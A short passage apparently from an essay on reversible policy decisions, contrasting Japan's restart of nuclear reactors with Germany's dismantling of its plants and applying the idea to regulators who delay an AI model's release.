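A mistake is recoverable in this sense if a country can still reverse the decision, even if some of the harm is permanent, like the deaths in cold Japanese homes. Japan kept many of its reactors and had restarted more than a dozen by 2025, after new safety reviews. Germany closed its last three in 2023 and began dismantling its plants, which made its decision much harder to reverse. A regulator who delays an AI model can keep the choice open by setting a date for the next decision and saying in advance which test results would allow the model's release.
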